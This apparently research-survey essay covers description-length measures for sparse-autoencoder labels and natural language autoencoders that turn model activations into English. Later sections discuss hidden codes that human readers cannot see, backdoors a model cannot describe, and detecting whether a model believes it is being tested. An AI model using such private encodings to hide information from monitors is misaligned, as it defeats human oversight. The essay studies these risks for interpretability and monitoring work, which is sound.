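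The length of the labels can matter for a small model with little data. Splitting the animal and color classifier into three blocks saved 272 bits but created two more blocks to label. At 104 bits each, the labels take 208 bits, so the split is still worthwhile. Labels of 139 characters each would add 361 bits, and the single block would then give the shorter total description.

Counting the glossary's length only once also hides most of the burden on a person. The glossary contains 2 million characters and would take about 28 hours to read at 200 words a minute. Spread over a billion tokens, that length is negligible for a machine that stores the glossary, but a person would still have to read and remember it.

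Suppose instead that the reader needs the full label each time a latent is active. With 65 active latents, the labels for one token take 6,760 bits, more than the 5,376 needed to send all 768 numbers of the activation. Someone who followed independent additivity literally would join all these labels together, and the explanation of one activation would be almost 900 words long.

This charge has the opposite fault, because it outweighs everything else. It favors dictionaries that use very few latents at a time, however many entries they contain. On handwritten digits, it would probably favor the latents that had memorized whole digits. It also counts a latent's description every time the latent is used, even though the reader may already know it. A reader who remembers the glossary needs only the latent's number, which takes 14.6 bits and is already included in the 1,405 bits.

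**A charge against predictions.** A label could instead earn back its cost by helping the reader predict the latent. Imagine a reader who has the text and the labels but cannot run the network. (A receiver who could run it would need no message at all.) The reader predicts the latent's value, and the sender transmits only a correction. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true values, and both roughly follow a bell curve, the label saves

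$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

bits each time the sender has to transmit a value. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 0.21 bits, so a label of 104 bits pays for itself after about 500 values. A correlation of 0.9 saves 1.2 bits and needs only 87 values.

| Label length | Bits per label | One-time charge, bits per token | Charge for every use, bits per token | Values needed at ρ = 0.5 | Values needed at ρ = 0.9 |
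|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 characters | 53 | 0.0013 | 3,465 | 257 | 45 |
| 55 characters | 72 | 0.0018 | 4,648 | 345 | 60 |
| 80 characters | 104 | 0.0026 | 6,760 | 501 | 87 |
| 139 characters | 181 | 0.0045 | 11,746 | 871 | 151 |

The figure for 41-character labels is probably too low, because a formal notation may need more bits per character than English prose. Even so, the table shows that counting the labels at every use takes more bits than the raw activation (5,376) only when labels are longer than about 64 characters.

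Weighing the length of labels against the bits their predictions save is the most useful of these schemes because it makes legibility matter without letting it dominate. If the labels for all 65 active latents reached a correlation of 0.9, they would save about 78 of the 1,405 bits. If the reader could also tell from the labels which latents were active, the labels could save up to 950 more. Savings this large can change which of two similar dictionaries has the shorter total.

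### Rare latents and vague labels

A label for a rare latent may save fewer bits than it takes to encode, because the latent is active so few times. Suppose a latent is active 100 times in the whole text and its label takes 104 bits. With a correlation of 0.5, the label saves only 21 bits. With a correlation of 0.9, it saves 120 bits, slightly more than it takes to encode.

But this calculation covers only the latent's strength once the reader knows it is active. A label that predicts when a rare latent is active can save many more bits. If a latent is active on one token in a million, reporting each activation takes about 21 bits, so a label that let the reader predict every activation would make up for its own length after five. A rare latent can therefore justify a label, provided the label is precise.

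The savings shrink quickly as labels become vaguer. Suppose a label fits a tenth of all tokens, including every token on which the latent is active. It narrows the search by a factor of ten and saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per occurrence, so a label of 104 bits needs 32 occurrences to make up for its own length. If it fits half of all tokens, it saves 1 bit per occurrence. A label like "things", which fits almost any token, saves essentially nothing, so the bits used to encode its six letters are wasted.

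The latent for Arabic script has a much better label. Arabic makes up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent but only 0.13% of the training text, so knowing which tokens are Arabic saves at least 7 bits per active token. The words "Arabic script" take about 17 bits to encode, so the label saves more bits than it uses after three active tokens.

Researchers already try to exclude vague labels by other means. Meng and colleagues instruct the language model that vets their training data to be conservative about labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words". Gauderis and colleagues note that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial, and require an interpretation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does. Weighing a label's length against how well it predicts has much the same effect without a list of forbidden words.

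It also discourages unnecessary detail. The net saving from a label has the same form as a quantity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to define when an explanation is hard to vary,

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. With a label's length as *k*, a phrase should stay in the label only if it improves the predictions by more bits than it costs.

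In a user study, Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 latents and asked them to write text that would activate each latent and a near miss that would not. One latent responded to variants of "expected to", but its English label also included the claim that the phrase often indicates anticipation. This led one participant to guess wrongly that a sentence only mentioning the phrase would not activate the latent. The extra words added bits to the label and made the prediction worse.

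For another latent, participants did worse with the shorter, formal label. It amounted to "days of the week", and many participants wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The English label added "indicating specific events", which led participants to write longer phrases that activated the latent more strongly. At 1.3 bits per character, the label's extra words add about 35 bits. If they raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6, they would save that many bits after about 310 values. Participants did as well or better with the shorter, formal labels for 9 of the 12 latents, but choosing labels by length alone would have given the wrong one for this latent.

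Any charge based on predictions has two limits. First, a low saving may be due to a poor label writer rather than an obscure latent, a confusion EleutherAI also found in label scores. A fair charge would use the best label at each length, but nobody can be sure of having found it. Second, the scheme gives no credit for describing a latent's effects. Sharkey argues that a complete description covers both what causes a feature to activate and what it does afterward. The latents that promote next tokens beginning with a certain letter would get little credit for their most informative label, unless the charge also covered predicting the network's output.

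### Two codes for one activation

Charging for labels assumes that an activation has a definite set of labels to charge for. Ayonrinde has argued that standard SAEs do not guarantee this. Suppose a dictionary contains the vectors $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+\alpha) f_1 + f_3.$$

Both sides give the same activation with two active latents, so their L0 and reconstruction error are equal. But a person would read the labels for $f_1$ and $f_2$ on one side and those for $f_1$ and $f_3$ on the other.

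Dictionary vectors normally have length one, but the argument still holds. Let $f_1$ = (1, 0), $f_2$ = (0, 1) and $f_3$ = (−0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) then equals both $f_1 + f_2$ and $1.75 f_1 + 1.25 f_3$. If the labels were perfect, the two explanations might still mean the same thing. Ayonrinde worries that real labels contain errors, and that when α is large, even small errors can make the two explanations very different.

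In practice, an SAE's encoder produces only one set of values for each activation. Ayonrinde replies that relying on that encoder is arbitrary, since another could produce different values with the same dictionary. The usual penalty on the sum of the values would also break the tie, since they add up to 2 in one code and 3 in the other. Ayonrinde considers this arbitrary too, because the case for sparsity doesn't justify choosing that sum over another measure of size.

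The proposed solution is to choose the code with the shorter description length. If $f_1$ usually has a value near 1, then 1 has a shorter codeword than 1.75, which favors $f_1 + f_2$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list uniqueness, unwanted feature splitting, and the choice of dictionary size as three problems that description length solved for SAEs.

That is too generous, because two codes can still tie in bits, though this should be less common. More importantly, the shorter code is chosen because its latents and values are common, whether or not its labels are accurate. If 1.75 were a typical value for $f_1$, and $f_3$ were a much more common latent than $f_2$, the same rule would choose the other code. Counting bits according to the labels' predictions would at least connect the choice to meaning, because a code becomes shorter when a reader could have predicted its latents from the text.

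Ayonrinde also found an apparent example in a published SAE for Gemma 2. Three of its dictionary vectors approximately satisfied the equation with α = 0.01. According to the vectors' published labels, one code described the activation purely in terms of symbols, while the other included expressions of inability.

With α that small, however, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are nearly the same vector. If the equation holds closely, their directions differ by less than one degree. The value of $f_1$ changes only from 1 to 1.01, a difference that rounding to 7 bits would usually erase. The example therefore shows two almost identical dictionary vectors with very different labels, rather than two different combinations of latents producing one activation. If the equation holds only loosely, the example fails because the two codes don't reconstruct the same activation.

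If two latents have nearly identical vectors but different labels, one of the labels may be wrong. The labels may also both be right, because an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the two latents could be active on different passages while adding nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. Merging them would then shorten the dictionary but leave one latent with two unrelated meanings. Comparing the passages that activate each latent would show which explanation is correct. The algebra is sound in either case, but a convincing example would need a much larger α.

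### Dependence on the language and the reader

The length of a label depends on the language. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, which applies the principle to grammars, describes the measure as invariant across representation languages, because it rests on Kolmogorov complexity. This means that if *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of *x* in two general-purpose programming languages, then

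$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le c,$$

where *c* is the length of a program that translates between the languages and does not depend on *x*. The invariance is real but gives little help with labels. If *c* were 10,000 bits, it would hardly matter for a decoder of 150 million bits, but it could completely reverse the order of two labels of about 100 bits each. The same source adds that, to simplify a description, one has to find the right representation.

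The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows that the length of a definition depends on which words a language already has. Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. English speakers need this long definition for "grue", but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. That definition is just as long, so length alone cannot determine which language has the natural words.

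SAEs can produce latents that resemble grue, such as one for words that start with S except for a list of absorbed words. An English label for this latent has to include the list, but the label would be short in a language with a single word for that category. A penalty on label length counts against such a latent only because English has no such word.

This dependence on language is less of a defect than it seems for a measure of legibility, because a latent is legible to a particular reader and the measure should change with the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition already includes a background theory, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that a model becomes harder to interpret as the gap between its parts and the interpreter's own concepts grows. They also respond to doubts that simple parts will be easy to interpret. A code can favor such parts in the hope that they will be, without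 assuming so, and if the hope is mistaken, the only penalty is a longer message.

Researchers can compare dictionaries fairly by first fixing the language, the reader and the instructions for writing labels. The instructions matter as much as the language. In the study by Boggust and colleagues, the gap in median label length between the two English methods was larger than the gap between the shorter English labels and the formal ones. The formal language did, however, make labels more consistent. When the researchers drew new examples for the same latent, the formal label was identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods.

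The drawback of this solution is that a short label shows only that a certain reader can describe the feature briefly, and is no longer evidence that the feature is real. Speakers of a language with "grue" would get different results from the same network.

A commenter on Sharkey's agenda guessed that a full description of a 10-terabyte network might need about 10 terabytes, or 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*, and that using human concepts might reduce this to 100,000 such books. No measurement supports the factor of 100, but it illustrates how much of a description's length may depend on what the reader already knows.

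### Short words and familiar words

A short word can also stand for a complicated concept. "Wedding" has seven letters, but explaining it to someone from a society without weddings would take pages. Counting words or concepts, as Sharkey suggests, would rate "wedding" as simple as "red". Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the same objection to parsimony, which counts very complex and very simple entities equally.

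In the extreme case, a researcher could give every latent a short invented name, but the supply of short names is limited. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^*k* predictors can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. In a dictionary of 25,000 equally common latents, names take at least 14.6 bits on average, and a name that short only identifies the latent, as its number would.

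An invented name is useful only to a reader who has learned what it means, so a complete count has to include the definition or examples that taught it. Millhouse's criterion similarly counts the program that connects an interpretation to a system. An existing word needs no new definition for readers who already know it, but other readers still need one. If a reader doesn't share the concept, the label leaves out information they need, and they make bad predictions. Boggust and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. Its formal label amounted to "musician", which wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would activate it strongly.

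Measuring labels with a language model introduces a different bias, because an efficient code based on the model's predictions gives likely phrases shorter codes. A stock phrase with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, while a phrase with a probability of one in a billion takes about 30, even if it expresses an equally simple idea. The code length therefore measures familiarity as much as simplicity. It could even favor the vague phrases that language models often write as labels.

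The same problem affects the suggestion in *Verbalized Machine Learning* that the length of the shortest effective text might estimate a model's Kolmogorov complexity. The text works only because a large language model carries it out, and much of the complexity is in that model. For example, the prompt "Translate this into Arabic" is short, but its length doesn't include what the model has learned about Arabic.

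Some bias toward familiar wording is welcome for latents that match existing concepts, because familiarity is part of legibility, but it is misleading for latents that need a new description. Weighing a label's encoded length against how much it improves predictions removes the advantage of empty stock phrases, which don't improve predictions however short their encoding is. To separate familiarity from simplicity, researchers could also measure how many examples a reader needs before predicting well. An unfamiliar but simple concept should take few examples, after which a short name is enough. A concept that is complicated for the reader should take many, even if each word in its label is common.

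### Unfamiliar features that may be real

The remaining objection follows from Dennett's criterion. If a pattern can be real whether or not anyone can name it, penalizing features for the words needed to describe them might remove real features from the dictionary because people find them strange. The base64 latent could have been removed before anyone understood it. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts would have been at a similar disadvantage, since people learned them from examples rather than from a short phrase.

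How serious this is depends on whether the charge applies to every use or only once. A charge for every use would be damaging, because an unfamiliar latent with a long label would add more bits each time it was active, and training could then drop it or split it into more familiar pieces. A one-time charge would do almost no harm, because even a 10,000-character label would add only 0.000013 bits per token over a billion tokens.

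Labels can be optional when their predictions have to save at least as many bits as the labels take to write down. A latent without a label then takes exactly as many bits as before, and a good label only reduces that number. Legible latents still have an advantage, so a dictionary of familiar features could beat one with a slightly shorter code but no usable labels. Researchers can report the bits for the activations and the savings from labels separately, so that this advantage isn't mistaken for evidence about the network.

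Under this scheme, a long definition can be worthwhile if the feature is common. A definition of 1,000 characters takes 1,300 bits, and with a correlation of 0.9 it saves that many bits after about 1,090 values. A latent active on one token in 10,000 produces that many values within 11 million tokens. If a latent is too rare for a definition to save more bits than it takes, the latent can stay in the dictionary under its number until someone finds a shorter description.

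## Using natural language itself as the code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses English text as its code instead of numbered latents. One language model turns an activation into a passage of text, and another rebuilds the activation from that passage alone. Because the code is already in words, there is no separate label to count. A passage that is good enough to rebuild the activation also explains it only if the words keep their ordinary meanings and the resulting claims are true of the network.

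### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three Claude models. The two halves of an NLA, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation from a layer about two-thirds of the way through that model, inserted in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It then writes four or five short snippets, totaling less than 500 tokens. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It processes the snippets, and a learned matrix and offset turn its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

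Training reduces the average of

$$\|x - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation, rescaled to length one, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Training on this error alone was unstable, because a plain copy of the model has never had an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and list what a model predicting the next word must be "thinking about", which in practice gave summaries of the text. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, the NLAs typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

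The two halves then trained together. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression from the verbalizer's descriptions. The verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning, which made descriptions more likely if they led to a smaller reconstruction error. It was also penalized for drifting from the way it wrote after the warm start. This stage raised the variance explained to 60–80%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while reconstruction improved. Sparse autoencoder training doesn't require legibility either, so any legibility has to emerge from sparsity. In an NLA, the researchers supply legibility at the start and rely on the penalty to preserve it.

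On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. But writing quality declined steadily, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed high and roughly flat. According to the forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. The false claims are usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions.

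The descriptions also have some causal connection to what the model does next. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already contained that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

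An NLA lacks the fixed list of parts that a dictionary provides. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which claim, and the verbalizer, which is a full language model, may infer things that the activation does not contain. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts, and toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

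### The length of a description in bits

At 1.3 bits per character and about four characters per token, a 500-token description takes about 2,600 bits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) limited descriptions for the smaller model Qwen3-8B to 150 tokens, or about 780 bits. The text is more fragmentary than normal prose late in training, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher.

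Some of these bits carry no information about the activation, because the verbalizer picks its words partly at random and would describe the same activation differently the next time. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B had a loss of 1.39 per token after the warm start, or about 2 bits if the loss is in nats, the usual unit. This is roughly how unpredictable the wording remains given the activation, so perhaps 300 of the 780 bits reflect arbitrary choices of phrase. The estimate is rough because reinforcement learning may make the wording more predictable.

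The reconstructor is also far larger than an SAE's decoder. It has 5 billion parameters, so sending it at 8 bits per parameter would add 40 bits per activation when spread over a billion activations, compared with 0.15 bits for the GPT-2 decoder. A receiver who already had the original model would need only the changes made in training.

These results don't show whether English or a dictionary gives the shorter code. The SAE that needed at most 1,405 bits per activation recovered 93% of the variance in GPT-2, while these NLAs recover less of the variance in other, much larger models. A fair comparison would use the same model, layer and level of accuracy for both.

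An NLA also has dark matter, the variance that its descriptions miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may contain some information in a form it can't put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unusual behavior, which researchers may be able to detect by other means even though the model can't describe it.

Quoting the original text would be a much shorter code than describing the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it explained 64% of the variance. At the same rate per token, those 12 tokens take about 62 bits. They also trained an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions instead of one. Its descriptions quoted more of the text, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens verbatim, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. This variant explained about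 80% of the variance and did not do noticeably worse on most of the researchers' other tests.

A quotation is legible, but it repeats text that anyone with the transcript already has and shows nothing about what the network did with that text. The descriptions in Anthropic's NLAs are shorter than the texts, so they can't quote them in full, but a stricter length limit could still push a verbalizer toward quoting the last few words instead of describing what the model had inferred.

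### Looking for a hidden code

The reconstructor might learn to extract information from details that mean nothing to people, such as the order of the snippets or the choice between two synonyms. People could then read the text without knowing what information it conveyed to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by changing the form of the descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstructions became. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. Compressing a description into two or three sentences, or removing its contradictory claims, did much more damage, but those changes also remove content.

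Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same in a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model not involved in training the NLA reworded each description while preserving its claims. This damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different conversation.

However, these tests detect only codes that depend on wording, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim, including the false ones. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote that a passage mentions a certain king when the activation was about land taxes. The reconstructor could learn this convention, which would work just as well if the description were translated into French. The description would pass the test and still mislead readers.

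In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found conventions of this kind in small artificial settings. Dingeto generated texts from templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false statements, so that changing one made the reconstruction worse. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never encountered this verbalizer's descriptions, the share of false statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements continued to matter. The false statements had been useful mainly to the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer, much as "lack" meant "in a single sentence" only to certain language models.

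Dingeto's remedy was to change the model under study by adding small predictors during training that rewarded it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial settings, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly, and the private conventions disappeared with almost no harm to the model's predictions. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but small language model. A simple classifier could read the chosen content reliably, but a new verbalizer stated it correctly less than half the time.

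There is also direct evidence that words in these descriptions keep their usual meanings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbalizers on combinations of activations absent from their training. The best-known example of such arithmetic is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives something close to "queen". Across about 30,000 combinations and four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word when the activations were taken at the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared. When the third word alone never led the verbalizer to mention the target, the combination still did 77% to 82% of the time. A purely private vocabulary would not produce the right English word so often. However, these are common words in simple relationships, so the result does not exclude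 private conventions for more complicated content.

Moving between labels and vectors is harder for individual latents. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, report informal tests in which they gave the reconstructor an SAE latent's label and compared the result with the latent's dictionary vector. The two almost always matched very poorly, probably because the reconstructor has learned to build whole activations from long descriptions, and a latent is only one part of an activation. The verbalizer sometimes produced reasonable labels when given a latent's vector.

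### Pictures instead of words

*Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) also requires a readable code, but uses pictures instead of language. A small network turns each activation, a list of 2,048 numbers from the language model LFM3-1.7B, into a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in 32 colors, and another small network rebuilds the activation from the picture. Each pixel takes 5 bits, so a picture takes 5,120 bits.

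When Furuichi and Tan trained only for reconstruction, the pictures looked like noise. They then added a penalty for differing from a simple symbol, such as a drawing of a ram, that matched the concept in the activation. Reconstruction became much less accurate:

| | Reconstruction error | Perplexity of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no pictures | none | 19.5 |
| Pictures trained for reconstruction only | 0.144 | 20.8 |
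| Pictures also trained to resemble symbols | 0.303 | 26.2 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The error was 0.601 at the positions where the researchers pushed hardest for a recognizable picture, compared with 0.164 without the push.

Even the recognizable pictures carried most of their information in a form people can't read. Furuichi and Tan took the pictures that most resembled their symbols and changed 1% of the pixels, about ten of them, to random colors. The pictures looked nearly the same, but perplexity rose from 41 to 84. Changing 5% raised it to 727. What a picture shows still has some influence. When they replaced a picture with another concept's picture, the word for the new concept became the most likely next token in 14 of 72 trials and was among the ten most likely in 37.

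The size of the vocabulary probably explains much of the conflict. There were only 1,613 symbols, so a picture that matched its symbol perfectly could convey at most 10.7 bits. Everything else about the activation would have to be encoded in small departures from the symbol. There are vastly more readable English messages of a few hundred bits than there were symbols. An NLA's reconstructor also starts as a language model that can already process English, while the network that decoded the pictures started with no knowledge of what they showed. Requiring readability therefore probably reduces accuracy less with a language than with a small set of pictures, although no experiment has compared the two on the same model.

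### Better reconstruction and better descriptions

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, reported that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. If this always held, researchers could get better explanations just by training for reconstruction. Comparisons between models suggest caution, since the NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for the two Haiku models but did best on four of the five tests.

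Bazzani and Mossing provide the most direct test of the claim. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in four ways, with three runs each, and tested the descriptions throughout 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Some tests checked whether a description revealed something about a text's author or period. Others concerned the model itself, such as whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, or what method the model had used to solve a math problem without writing out any steps. Another test checked whether the descriptions revealed a secret word that other researchers had trained versions of the model to conceal.

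All the scores improved dramatically over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving but the tests diverged:

| Information in the descriptions | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| The secret word, or a concept the researchers had added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a hint had influenced the answer, and the age of a blog's author | Little further change |
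| The method for a math problem, and the historical period of a book | Declined |

The declines show that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information was in the activations but contributed too little to reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaced it with things that contributed more. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so including one detail can mean leaving out another. A math method may account for very little of the variation between activations even if it is what a person wants to know. Similarly, the coffee shop was easy to name but too rare to be given a dictionary entry.

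Where scores stayed level, the cause may instead be that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, in which case no description could reveal it.

The descriptions were still useful. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B identified an author's age group or native language, or a book's period, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Its activations evidently contained information that direct questions about the text could not elicit.

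Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding one of the improved NLAs for accuracy during the last 50 rounds of training. Another model checked each description against the text and its likely continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalizing false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only meaningful drawback was that the descriptions mentioned artificially added concepts less often.

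Rewarding truth throughout training worked badly because the descriptions became vague. One text was an announcement of a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA rewarded for truth from the beginning described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting". This description is less likely to be false, but it narrows down the activation less. Neither reconstruction error nor a reward for truth is enough alone, because reconstruction error discourages vagueness without requiring truth, while a reward for truth allows vagueness.

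### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Philosophical objections to NLAs go further than the false claims they produce. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation:

1. The score measures how closely the reconstructor recovers an activation from a text.
2. To score well, the text only has to identify the activation, which means distinguishing it from others.
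3. A text can identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does in the network.
4. Therefore, a good score does not show that the account is true.

They imagine a description that says an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", where the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the activation, and the claim about softening bad news describes its role. Suppose someone replaced that claim with one about estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction, so a false account that left the reconstruction unchanged would score just as well.

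This argument applies to the mistake of taking good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is right. The mistake is easier to make with NLAs than with dictionaries, because an NLA's code and explanation are the same sentences. Nobody would make it with an SAE, whose code is a set of numbered latents with separate labels.

The training experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the third premise, at least for claims about the text. It involved two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way. The other's warm start used descriptions that Claude had been told to make related to the text but entirely false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only reconstruction, as usual.

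| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Claims judged accurate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 61%, 70% | 21%, 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 33%, 68% | 0.08%, 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but almost none of its claims were accurate. The ordinary NLA also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved, whereas the rate of false claims from Anthropic's NLA stayed flat.

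In this experiment, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when the rest of the description was false. That word may have been enough to reconstruct much of the activation, since an NLA trained to write only about the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn, and a false claim that changes with the activation can provide a good deal of information about it. In another experiment, the researchers ended every description for the warm start with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 rounds, as it was always the same and so provided no information about the activation.

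The best evidence that truth helps reconstruction comes from an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims from descriptions one at a time. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that removing false claims related to the subject also increased the error more than removing unrelated ones. They conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help because they are usually the closest. The claims also all concerned the text, so the experiment did not test any account of what an activation does.

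Dingeto's audit of a released NLA fits this reading. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, and the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the words apparently matter mainly for the general subject they convey. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

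The steering results are a stronger objection to the argument. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme. In another experiment, the prompt included a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, and the resulting change to the activations made odd answers more common. These words described the situation without naming the desired answer, and the model responded as their meaning would suggest.

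Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the words makes a difference. In their view, the edited words select another region of activation space, and researchers learn what that region does from the change in the model's behavior, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the reward experiment leaves open whether the activation represents a belief, the instructions in the prompt or a tendency toward certain answers. This reply preserves the conclusion about the score but limits what that conclusion rules out. An NLA can still produce true explanations, and the reconstructor makes them easier to test by turning an edited sentence into a change that researchers can apply to the model.

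Denamganaï tested separately whether the NLA's descriptions identify an activation and whether they describe it correctly. The reconstructor turned different descriptions into activations, which were then compared with the original activation. The NLA's own description produced a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It produced a closer match than versions of itself with a single claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", 60.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This second result is compatible with chance, because it comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

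The experiment probably makes the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed the original description was true, but many specific claims in such descriptions are false. If a claim was false before it was altered, neither version was correct, and there was no reason for the original to score higher. The altered versions also kept 96% to 98% of the original wording, so any difference in score was likely to be small. A better comparison would include only claims already checked against the conversation.

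Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying and characterizing claims separately, along with the error rate for claims that people can check. Researchers would then test a sample of the characterizing claims by editing them. If an edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the claim. If the edit changes the reconstruction, researchers can apply the difference to the model and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

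Such tests work well for a planned rhyme, because the prediction is specific. They are harder to use for checking whether a model believes it is being tested, which is one of Anthropic's main uses for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, and that making the prompts more realistic reduced these mentions. Steering the model toward or away from awareness of testing also changed how often they appeared, in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks could have produced the same results. To distinguish such an activation from a belief about being tested, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to consider real, and realistic ones that it has good reason to consider tests.
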